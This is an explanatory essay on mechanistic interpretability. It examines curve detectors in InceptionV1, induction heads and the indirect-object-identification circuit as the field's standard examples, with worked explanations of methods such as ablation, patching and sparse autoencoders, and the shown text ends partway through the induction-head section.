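# Curve detectors, induction heads and indirect object identification as standard examples in interpretability

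## What a standard example does in a science, and the terms these ones need

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Developers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and it produces no description of what those numbers mean. Researchers try to work out their meaning by examining and altering the network's internal states.

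Newcomers to interpretability usually start from three case studies. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI described neurons that detect curves in an image classifier and traced how earlier neurons give rise to them. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) mapped the parts of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that pick the right name at the end of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still uses induction heads as a worked case study in three chapters and illustrates the search for a task's circuit with the name-picking task.

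*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. Why does a field of that size teach from so few cases, and were those cases solved correctly?

### Learning from solved problems

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists learn their trade mainly from concrete solved problems, which he called "exemplars" in a postscript to the 1970 edition. Students meet them in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters. All physicists, for instance, begin with the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of the planets.

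Kuhn argued that students learn part of a science's content by solving its standard problems, whereas the usual view is that the theory contains the knowledge and the exercises only give practice in applying it. A student who can recite Newton's second law, f = ma, does not yet know what to count as the force or the acceleration in an actual pendulum. The law also changes form from case to case. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), and for a simple pendulum it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems. The difficulty goes away when they see a new problem as like one they have already solved. Researchers work this way too. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as like a pendulum with all its weight at a point. Huygens then treated a real, extended pendulum as a collection of Galileo's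 point pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the flow as like Huygens's pendulum.

Scientists therefore learn both a method and a standard from an exemplar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and is the standard for judging proposed solutions. Scientists judge by similarity to the exemplar, without a written rule, so work that copies an exemplar can repeat its weaknesses. Wide use does not show that an exemplar is correct, since Kuhn's examples include Aristotle's analysis of motion and Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions.

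In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened OpenAI's work on curve detectors, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm felt "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today". Researchers disagreed about what to study, which methods to use and how to evaluate results. Some wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, while others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, and to make claims about it that an experiment could prove false.

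True statements about a whole network are hard to establish, so Olah and colleagues proposed in "Zoom In" to make claims about small groups of connected neurons. Someone who understands such a group should be able to predict what will change when its connections change, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. They acknowledged that these claims cover far less than the behaviour of the model, but hoped that researchers could eventually break large claims down into small ones. The online journal Distill published the essay and built a series around it, on the premise that the natural unit of publication was a short paper on one circuit or one small family of features. This was close to a programme for producing exemplars, and Olah and colleagues presented their seven arguments about curve detectors as a toolkit for testing other features as well.

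*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field, but agreement on how to evaluate results has been slower to arrive. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues list the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem, and complain of incompatible metrics and of results reported on carefully selected examples. Without common rules, researchers rely more on the famous examples to show what a good result looks like. Whether each example deserves this role depends on what the researchers claimed, what evidence they had, and what later tests found.

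### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, passes it through layers of neurons, and returns a score for each category it has learned. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and, in the network discussed here, replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU step). The result is the neuron's activation. Leaving the constant aside, inputs of 2 and 1 with weights of 3 and −4 give an activation of 2. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −2 and the activation is 0. An earlier neuron can therefore excite a later one through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

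The best-studied curve detectors are in InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. It is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a neuron that responds to a curve does so wherever the curve appears. Because these weights cover a patch, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, 5 by 5 for the curve detectors, which researchers can view as an image.

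### Inside a transformer

Induction heads and the name-picking circuit belong to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. For every position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token and its place in the text. Each component reads from that list and adds something to it. After layer l the stream is

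hₗ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₗ + MLPₗ)

where h₀ is the starting code, and Attn and MLP are the contributions of each layer's two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one; each head calculates how much to draw from every position and what to carry over. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) consists of ordinary neurons and works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, 144 heads altogether.

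At the end, the model converts the stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head contributed to a given logit. The result is approximate because the model also applies a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. Sometimes a single neuron represents it. More generally, Olah and colleagues identified features with directions, meaning fixed weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, a feature along the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that raising or lowering a feature should change the model's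 behaviour in the corresponding way.

The word "circuit" has two senses. For Olah and colleagues, a circuit is a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. Wang and colleagues instead used the model's components, mainly attention heads, as nodes, and acknowledged that this definition was coarser. In a graph of features, every node already has a meaning, and a reader can follow the individual weights from one to the next. A graph of heads shows which parts matter for a behaviour, but researchers need separate experiments to find out what each head does. The curve-detector studies use the first definition, while the work on induction heads and on GPT-2 small uses the second. The attribution graphs of 2025, which trace a model's computation on a single prompt, again use features as nodes.

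Features are harder to find when they share neurons. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two neurons each respond to five unrelated features, the single connection between them could reflect any of 25 connections between features. They attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. In one layer, they found a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

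For example, two neurons can hold three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. When two features are present at once, each reads as only 0.5 and the scheme starts to fail. Larger layers have more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can also arise in a layer that has enough neurons for all its features.

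The main tool for taking superposed features apart is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations h of one layer. It turns h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations D(z). The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a chosen penalty λ, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then name each feature from the inputs that activate it most. The method's known faults include duplicated features and features with no causal role. None of the three original case studies used this method.

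### Removing parts and swapping them

A model may not use a circuit that looks plausible, so researchers test the circuit by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution and measure how the output changes. Later layers must still receive some value in its place, and researchers can choose from several.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They chose mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes the information that varies across those texts and keeps what they share. For example, if a head always outputs a name but the name varies, the average still indicates a name but no longer indicates which one. Resample ablation uses the component's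 output on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation over zero ablation because they keep the model's activations closer to their usual range.

Mean and resample ablation can still disagree because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, mean ablation averages the activations while resample ablation averages the effects. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the rest. Mean ablation gives the later layers a 5, a value they never otherwise receive. Resampling gives them a 0 or a 10, and the researcher averages the outcomes over many runs. Such choices can change a finding, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave them implicit.

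Activation patching is more selective. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's values with the saved ones. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would pick out components that track the language, and might not affect factual recall.

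The direction of the copy also matters. Copying values from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary to the behaviour, while copying normal values into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, spoiling either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing. If either component is enough on its own, spoiling one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. A researcher who runs only one test can therefore miss a component that matters, and language models do contain backup components like these.

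All these experiments need a measure of the output. For the name-picking task, it is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. If Mary's logit is 15 and John's is 11.5, the difference is 3.5. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, the model then gives Mary e^3.5, or about 33, times the probability of John. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A component that adds 1 to the logit of every name leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure separates choosing between the two names from the simpler task of predicting that a name comes next. A component that adds 2 to Mary's logit raises the difference by 2 whatever the starting logits, while the same addition could raise her probability by one percentage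 point or forty, depending on where it started.

The measure can mislead when a patch simply damages the model. Suppose the model gives Mary a score of 11 and John 14 on an altered prompt, a difference of −3, where the normal prompt gives +3. A patch that damages the computation and leaves both names at 5 brings the difference to 0, so it looks as if it had restored half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each name's score separately.

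## 2020–2021: curve detectors in an image classifier

The work on curve detectors began with three general claims about neural networks, which Olah and colleagues proposed in "Zoom In". The first was that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, often to single neurons. The second was that the weights between features form circuits, which researchers can read as meaningful algorithms. The third and most ambitious, called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They called all three claims speculative and compared them with the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the basic unit of living things, but wrong that cells form in much the same way as crystals.

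Many researchers doubted the claim about features, because a neuron may respond to photographs of dogs' heads without detecting heads. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gave the example of a neuron that responds to such photographs. It might detect heads, snouts with a lot of space around them, or a texture of fur that occurs only on heads, and the photographs alone cannot show which.

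The OpenAI group chose curves as a test case because they fall between the features researchers accepted and the ones they disputed. Almost everyone agreed that the first layer of an image classifier detects edges, but many doubted that later layers detect ears or cars. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Researchers can draw artificial curves with any radius and angle, and they can trace every connection back to the image because the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels. Still, programmers have long struggled to write software that finds curves in ordinary photographs, and InceptionV1 was never trained to find them, only to pick the right category for an image, such as a breed of dog.

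### Ten neurons and four claims

InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves in four successive layers. The group focused on ten of them in mixed3b, the fifth layer of the network. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation. If the ten were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart. They respond a little more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and when short lines meet the curve at right angles, like the marks around a clock face. The group had several possible explanations for the response to short lines but did not favour any of them. Many curved objects have such marks, but the response could also be a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors. Neurons for circles, spirals and S-shapes also use curves, but the group did not count them as curve detectors.

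"These neurons detect curves" can mean several things, and the group thought that some disagreements came from mixing them up. They therefore made four separate claims:

- Causality: the curve itself makes the neuron fire, and not something else that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neuron has no second function of any importance.
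- Family: together, the neurons cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them (feature visualization, dataset examples, synthetic examples and joint tuning) concern the images that make a neuron fire. The other three concern the weights: how the network builds the detectors, how later neurons use them, and whether a person can build working copies by hand.

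### Which images make the neurons fire

In feature visualization, a program adjusts an image until one neuron fires as strongly as possible. For the curve detectors, the result was always a curve, even when Olah and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety. They regarded this as causal evidence, because everything in the final image is there to raise the neuron's activation. But the method shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, so a neuron that also fires weakly for something quite different could produce the same picture.

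To fill that gap, the group closely studied one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b), on patches of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set. The neuron fires on about 11% of patches. Its average value before the ReLU step is about −200, so a typical patch leaves it far from firing. The group sampled patches from the whole range of values. Those with the highest values contained clear curves at the expected angle, and those with weakly positive values contained curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect. Patches with values near zero contained mostly straight lines or no arcs at all. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

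Many of the photograph patches that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so the patches alone could suggest that it detects clocks. To find out which part of a patch mattered, the group calculated how much each earlier neuron had contributed to 3b:379's value before the ReLU. They then applied feature visualization to all the contributions at once, and the resulting pictures showed that curves had raised or lowered the value.

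For a more independent check, Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, sorted over 800 patches by hand without seeing their activations. Each 100-unit band of activation supplied the same number of patches. Cammarata sorted them into four categories: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and curve facing more than 45 degrees the wrong way. The categories separated well by activation, and patches with strong activations almost always showed a curve.

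Strong activations are very rare, however, because their frequency falls exponentially with their size. When the neuron fires, it usually fires weakly, and the labels at weak activations are much more mixed. The group therefore asked how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output. For example, if a neuron gives 0 on 89 patches, 10 on ten patches and 200 on one, its average is 3, and the single strong response contributes two thirds of that. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

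The group attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began seeing after-images, and the contribution pictures showed faint curves in patches labelled as unrelated. This explanation is plausible, but the pictures are weaker evidence than the blind labels. They are built from the earlier neurons with large weights to 3b:379, and many of those neurons are curve detectors themselves, so the pictures will tend to contain curves.

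Drawn images avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows exactly what is in them. The group varied the radius and orientation of simple drawn curves and measured each neuron's response. The most effective curves raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Straight edges at the right angle produced a partial response, which makes sense if a straight line is a curve of infinite radius. The group also drew sharp corners to test whether the neurons would respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. A corner excited a neuron when one of its arms lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew steadily as the group rounded the corner.

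In the same drawings, changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The group called the detectors fragile and expected that someone who could alter every pixel, not just angle and curvature, would find worse cases. The drawn curves also have no clutter around them, so they can't be used to measure how often something else in a photograph activates the neuron.

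Joint tuning tests whether the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles. The group took photographs that excite one detector and rotated them. As the first detector's response faded, the neighbouring detector began to fire. Olah and colleagues concluded in "Zoom In" that the detectors cover the full 360 degrees, but the more detailed measurements with drawn curves showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. The group reported that double curve detectors, other neurons in the layer that respond to curves at two very different orientations, partly fill the gaps.

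### Reading the algorithm from the weights

All of these experiments examine only the neuron's input and output. The curve detectors became famous largely because the group also explained what happens in between. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set out to recover the whole algorithm from the weights and then use its main ideas to build their own network. Rohin Shah, summarising the article for the Alignment Newsletter, put the circuit at around 50,000 parameters.

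The network builds curve detectors in stages. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to a short edge at a particular angle and position. Later neurons combine these into rough line segments, then into proper lines and small early curves. Finally, the detectors in mixed3b combine the lines and early curves into larger curves. At each stage, the large positive weights follow the outline of the shape that the neuron detects.

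"Zoom In", by Olah and colleagues, shows the 5 by 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve running in the right direction at each point along the arc. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

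Suppose, to simplify, that the arc covers five positions and that every weight on it is 1 or −1. A full curve at the right orientation activates the matching early detector at all five positions, for a total of 5. A fragment that covers two positions gives 2. If the detectors for the opposite orientation fire at all five positions, the total is −5, which ReLU turns into 0. The negative weights help distinguish curves that bend upwards from curves that bend downwards. Both run in the same direction at their midpoint, so a detector that only added up short edges would partly confuse them. The negative weights may also explain why the early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the ones in mixed3b do not respond to them.

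This reading leaves out a nonlinearity and many small weights. In InceptionV1, these connections pass through a narrow intermediate step with its own ReLU, but the published grids multiply the two sets of weights together as if that ReLU were absent. Many of the smaller weights have no known role. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing among them, but the small weights could still have a combined effect, since the main weights show only what the circuit mostly computes.

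The weights going out of the curve detectors also suggest that these neurons detect curves. Neurons in the next layer that respond to circles receive positive weights from curve detectors arranged around a ring. Others respond to what the group called evolutes, in which the curves face away from the centre. If the ten neurons detected something else, it would be a strange coincidence that their outputs fit together into round shapes.

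### Rotated copies

A person could not easily keep 50,000 separate numbers in mind. The circuit is manageable because so much of it repeats. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described the pattern with a definition from group theory. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of ten curve activations at one position, and g is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees. Rotating the image shifts the ten numbers along the list. If the detector for 0 degrees gives 8 and the rest give 0, then after a 36-degree rotation the detector for 36 degrees should give 8.

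The weights have the same symmetry. If T rotates a feature, then the weights from feature a to feature b satisfy, approximately,

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

with the grid of weights itself rotated too. Someone who understands how one curve detector works therefore understands, more or less, how the others work. Shah estimated that this reduces the amount to be explained by a factor of about 50. The symmetry is never exact. Olah and colleagues illustrated it with four detectors 90 degrees apart, which they had picked because their weights were unusually clean. They warned that a member of a family can have slightly different connections, so that a researcher who relies on the symmetry may miss the exception.

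They also used it to predict that, if rotated copies are a real part of how the network works, a network forced to have them should learn the same kinds of feature. They trained a network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated versions each. Its accuracy was abysmal because nobody had tuned it, but the layer corresponding to mixed3b learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur, much like those in InceptionV1. The test was useful because the result could easily have been different.

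*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a reason for the pattern. It proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant, then some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof assumes that the function determines the weights closely enough. Mathematicians have proved this for many types of network and only conjecture it for others. InceptionV1 is not guaranteed to be exactly equivariant to rotations of a photograph, and its curve family has gaps, so the theorem explains a general tendency better than it explains these ten neurons.

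### The handmade copy

For the last of the seven arguments, the group wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network, following their account of the algorithm. According to Olah's talk, the program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. Shah reports that the person who chose the weights did so without looking at the original ones. In *Curve Circuits*, the artificial and original neurons respond to drawn curves in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

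An explanation that leaves out something essential will usually fail this test, because a network with a missing step does not work. Shah considered the copy powerful evidence that at least one person understood the circuit. But it shows only that the algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves. InceptionV1 might reach a similar result partly by other means, so the argument also needs evidence from the original weights. The handmade detectors were also less robust than the real ones to colour and texture. The group considered generality part of curve detection and made it one of their four claims about the natural neurons, so the copy lacks a property it should have, and the simple account must leave out some of the weights that provide it.

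### Doubts about the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues later challenged feature visualization in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023). They built networks for which the method produces arbitrary pictures, unrelated to how the network processes natural images. This required deliberate tampering, but they also found that normal networks process the method's optimised images very differently from natural ones. They proved that the method gives reliable knowledge only for a very small class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

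Doubts about feature visualization weaken the case for curve detectors less than they would for most features. The tests with drawn curves, rotated photographs and blind labels do not depend on feature visualization at all. The contribution pictures that the group used to explain away the remaining 45% of activation do depend on it. The reading of the weights also depends on it, to a lesser degree, because the group identified earlier neurons mainly by their visualizations. Researchers often study features deeper in a network with visualizations and a few top photographs, so they have much less evidence that is independent of visualization.

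### The missing detectors

The ten curve neurons leave gaps between the angles they respond to. If the network represents curves at every angle, these neurons individually can't account for all of them, but with superposition, combinations of neurons could represent the rest. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers and tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI group had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles where no neuron did, filling several of the gaps.

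Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve detectors. It split mainly into three features: one for each of the two orientations, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature activations. As the penalty rose, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This supports the idea that the neuron stores two separate features, but the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses, and the data do not determine which value is right. Gorton described the study as a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic survey.

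A sparse autoencoder splits the ten curve neurons into a larger number of features, which raises the question of how many curve detectors there really are. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue that this question is badly posed because the network represents a curve's orientation as a position on one continuous, closed loop in activation space. Neurons and autoencoder features each respond to a slice of the loop. A sparse autoencoder has to cut the loop up because each of its features can only be a single direction.

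Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, groups directions into blocks and limits how many blocks can be active at once, instead of how many directions. Within an active block, the activations can vary freely. Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions and found one that stayed active for curves at every orientation. They then rotated a drawn curve through all angles θ and recorded the block's contribution m(θ). Since m(θ) returns to its starting point after a full turn, it can be written as a sum of waves:

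m(θ) = c + Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where c, aₖ and bₖ are fixed vectors. The wave with k = 1 accounts for 59% of the variance. It repeats only after a full turn, so it distinguishes a curve from the same curve upside down. The wave with k = 2 (18%) is the same for both, and the wave with k = 3 (12%) repeats every 120 degrees.

A simple calculation shows how a neuron with a narrow preference can come from such a loop. If a neuron reads only the first wave, its response is cos θ, which stays positive until the curve is 90 degrees off. If it adds the first three waves in equal parts, its response is

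cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ

which is 3 at the preferred angle, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at both 90 and 180 degrees. The higher waves make the detector more selective. A neuron that reads mainly the second wave would respond equally to a curve and its upside-down version, and Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of neurons in InceptionV1 repeat after 180 degrees.

This account is simpler than a long list of detectors, but the method favours it, because a featurizer that allows 16-dimensional blocks can find a loop where an ordinary autoencoder cannot. Fel and colleagues note that enough waves can describe almost any pattern, and compare their result with a random baseline. For curves, they measured activations without changing them. Their evidence shows that the loop describes the layer well, but not whether later layers use the loop as a whole or only read individual neurons.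 In a post about the method, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun call any featurizer a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured, and doubt that theirs will be right everywhere.

### How the claims stand

The group established the causal claim it intended to make, that curves make these neurons fire. Researchers who study language models usually also want to know how a component affects the model's output, which none of the seven arguments measures. Olah's talk describes such a test for a different neuron, which detects heads and necks facing right. When the group removed that neuron, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A comparable measurement for the curve detectors would show how much the classifier relies on them.

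Generality holds for radius, colour and brightness, but minute changes to a drawing can disrupt the response. Purity is the least certain of the four claims. The evidence for it is strong at high activations, where the hand labels are clear, but much weaker at the low activations that make up most of the neuron's activity. The claim that the family covers every angle was wrong about the ten neurons, which leave gaps. It looks more plausible for the whole layer than it did in 2020, because Gorton found the missing angles there, as did Fel and colleagues.

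The work on curve detectors supported the claim about circuits more than the other two claims in "Zoom In". The group explained the main connections well enough to rebuild them, and the symmetry led to a successful prediction. If Fel and colleagues are right, the natural unit for curves is a loop that spans several directions, and the claim about features needs amending. Many researchers would still call that loop a feature, even though it isn't a single direction.

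Universality had the weakest support. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1, and saw the same low-level features in models trained on photographs of places and in plain networks they trained themselves. They described this evidence as anecdotal and wrote that establishing the claim properly would require showing that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models and that the same weights connect them. All the networks they listed are convolutional and learned from photographs, so the resemblance may be partly due to their shared design. There are also hints from biology. When researchers ran a procedure similar to feature visualization on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective images was a circle with short lines sticking out of it.

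Researchers learned from curve detectors to test a feature in several ways that are unlikely to fail together, and to look at weak activations as well as the most striking examples. Gorton followed this practice, sampling images from ten bands of activation for each feature. Researchers also used curve detectors to try out new tools. Fel and colleagues checked their method on InceptionV1's curves, where the answer was, in their words, "known in advance", and then used the same experiment to revise that answer.

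Studying the curve family this thoroughly took months, though the group had expected to spend a week on it. In 2020, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, but they had examined most of those far less closely than these ten.

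## 2021–2022: induction heads and the claim about in-context learning

Researchers could view a curve detector's weights as small pictures. A language model's weights have no such layout, and its residual stream has no neurons to visualise, so a team at Anthropic led by Chris Olah, who had worked on curve detectors, used algebra instead. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), they multiplied out the weight matrices of transformers with at most two layers to see what each part did. To make this possible, they removed the MLPs and kept only the attention heads. They called this a major weakness because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

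### Where to look and what to copy

Two separate matrices control where an attention head looks and what it carries over. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, the head adds to it

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ)

The head uses the query-key matrix W_QK to score each earlier position j against the current position i. Softmax turns these scores into fractions Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, which form the head's attention pattern. The output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head writes if it attends to position j. Both matrices are products of two smaller ones: W_QK = W_QᵀW_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. The score is high when the current position's query, W_Q xᵢ, matches the earlier position's key, W_K xⱼ.

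If the attention pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the tokens. In a one-layer model, researchers can therefore multiply W_OV by the matrix that maps tokens into the stream and the one that maps the stream to logits. The resulting table lists how much attending to each token would change the logit of every possible next token. A similar product for W_QK gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

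Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries in the tables and found that heads in one-layer models mostly store "skip-trigrams", such as "keep … in mind". When the current token is "in" and "keep" came earlier, the head raises the logit of "mind". The tables also explain some mistakes. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on the current token. By a rough measure, ten of the twelve heads in one such model mainly copied, raising the logit of whichever token they attended to. But they could copy a word only to places where it was plausible in general, because they had no information about what had followed the current token earlier in the text.

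### The induction algorithm, token by token

In a two-layer model, the first layer changes the residual stream before the second layer reads it. An earlier head can therefore affect a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues called Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves. Induction heads depend mainly on K-composition.

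Given the text "green tea and green", which has the form [A][B] … [A], a model that has picked up the pattern should predict "tea".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at "tea" now holds two facts: the token here is "tea", and the token before it was "green". The stream at "and" likewise records that "tea" came before it.
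2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the final "green" from the current token. It forms the keys from the copied information about preceding tokens. The query for "green" therefore matches the key at "tea".
3. The head's output-value matrix reads the other fact stored there, that the token is "tea", and raises the logit of "tea" as the next token.

Suppose the match has a score of 5 and the other four positions, including a start marker, have scores of 0. The head then puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of its attention on "tea". If nothing matches, the head attends mostly to the start marker and adds almost nothing.

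In the algebra, K-composition appears as an extra term in the score. The stream at position j contains both xⱼ and what the previous-token head copied from xⱼ₋₁, so the score includes

xᵢᵀ W_QK W_OV′ xⱼ₋₁

where W_OV′ belongs to the previous-token head. This term compares the current token with the one before position j. Someone who saw only the attention pattern would see the final "green" attending to "tea" and would miss the earlier "green" that caused it to do so.

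### Why one layer is not enough

The text "green tea and green" gives a reason to predict "tea" next, while "black tea and green" does not. In a one-layer model, the residual stream at "tea" contains only that token and its position, so a head at the final "green" gives "tea" the same attention score in both texts. The head can distinguish them only if a head in an earlier layer has copied the preceding token into the stream at "tea".

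Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this observation into a theorem in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They define a model's size as the number of heads times the dimension of the stream times the bits of precision. A one-layer transformer needs a size at least proportional to n to always give the right answer on sequences of n tokens. With two layers, a size proportional to log n is enough.

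The proof uses a communication puzzle. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob needs one of them but cannot tell her which, so she must send at least k bits. They build a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows one of Bob's symbols. Bob writes "?" before the bit he needs and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". A model that performs induction will output whatever followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob needs. In a single layer, each token's contribution to the last position does not depend on its neighbours, so Alice can add up the contributions of her own tokens and send Bob only the totals, which take roughly hmp bits. Because she must send at least k bits, no one-layer model with hmp much smaller than k can perform induction.

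The theorem explains why a two-layer model can do the task at a smaller size, but it does not rule out one-layer models of ordinary size. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product hmp is about 147,000, more than the bound requires for a text of 8,192 tokens. The evidence that training does not produce induction heads in one-layer models comes from experiments. Elhage and colleagues found none in theirs, and Sanford and colleagues cite a group that had trouble training one-layer models to do the task.

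### Checking the account against the weights

Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. This is harder than ordinary text because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

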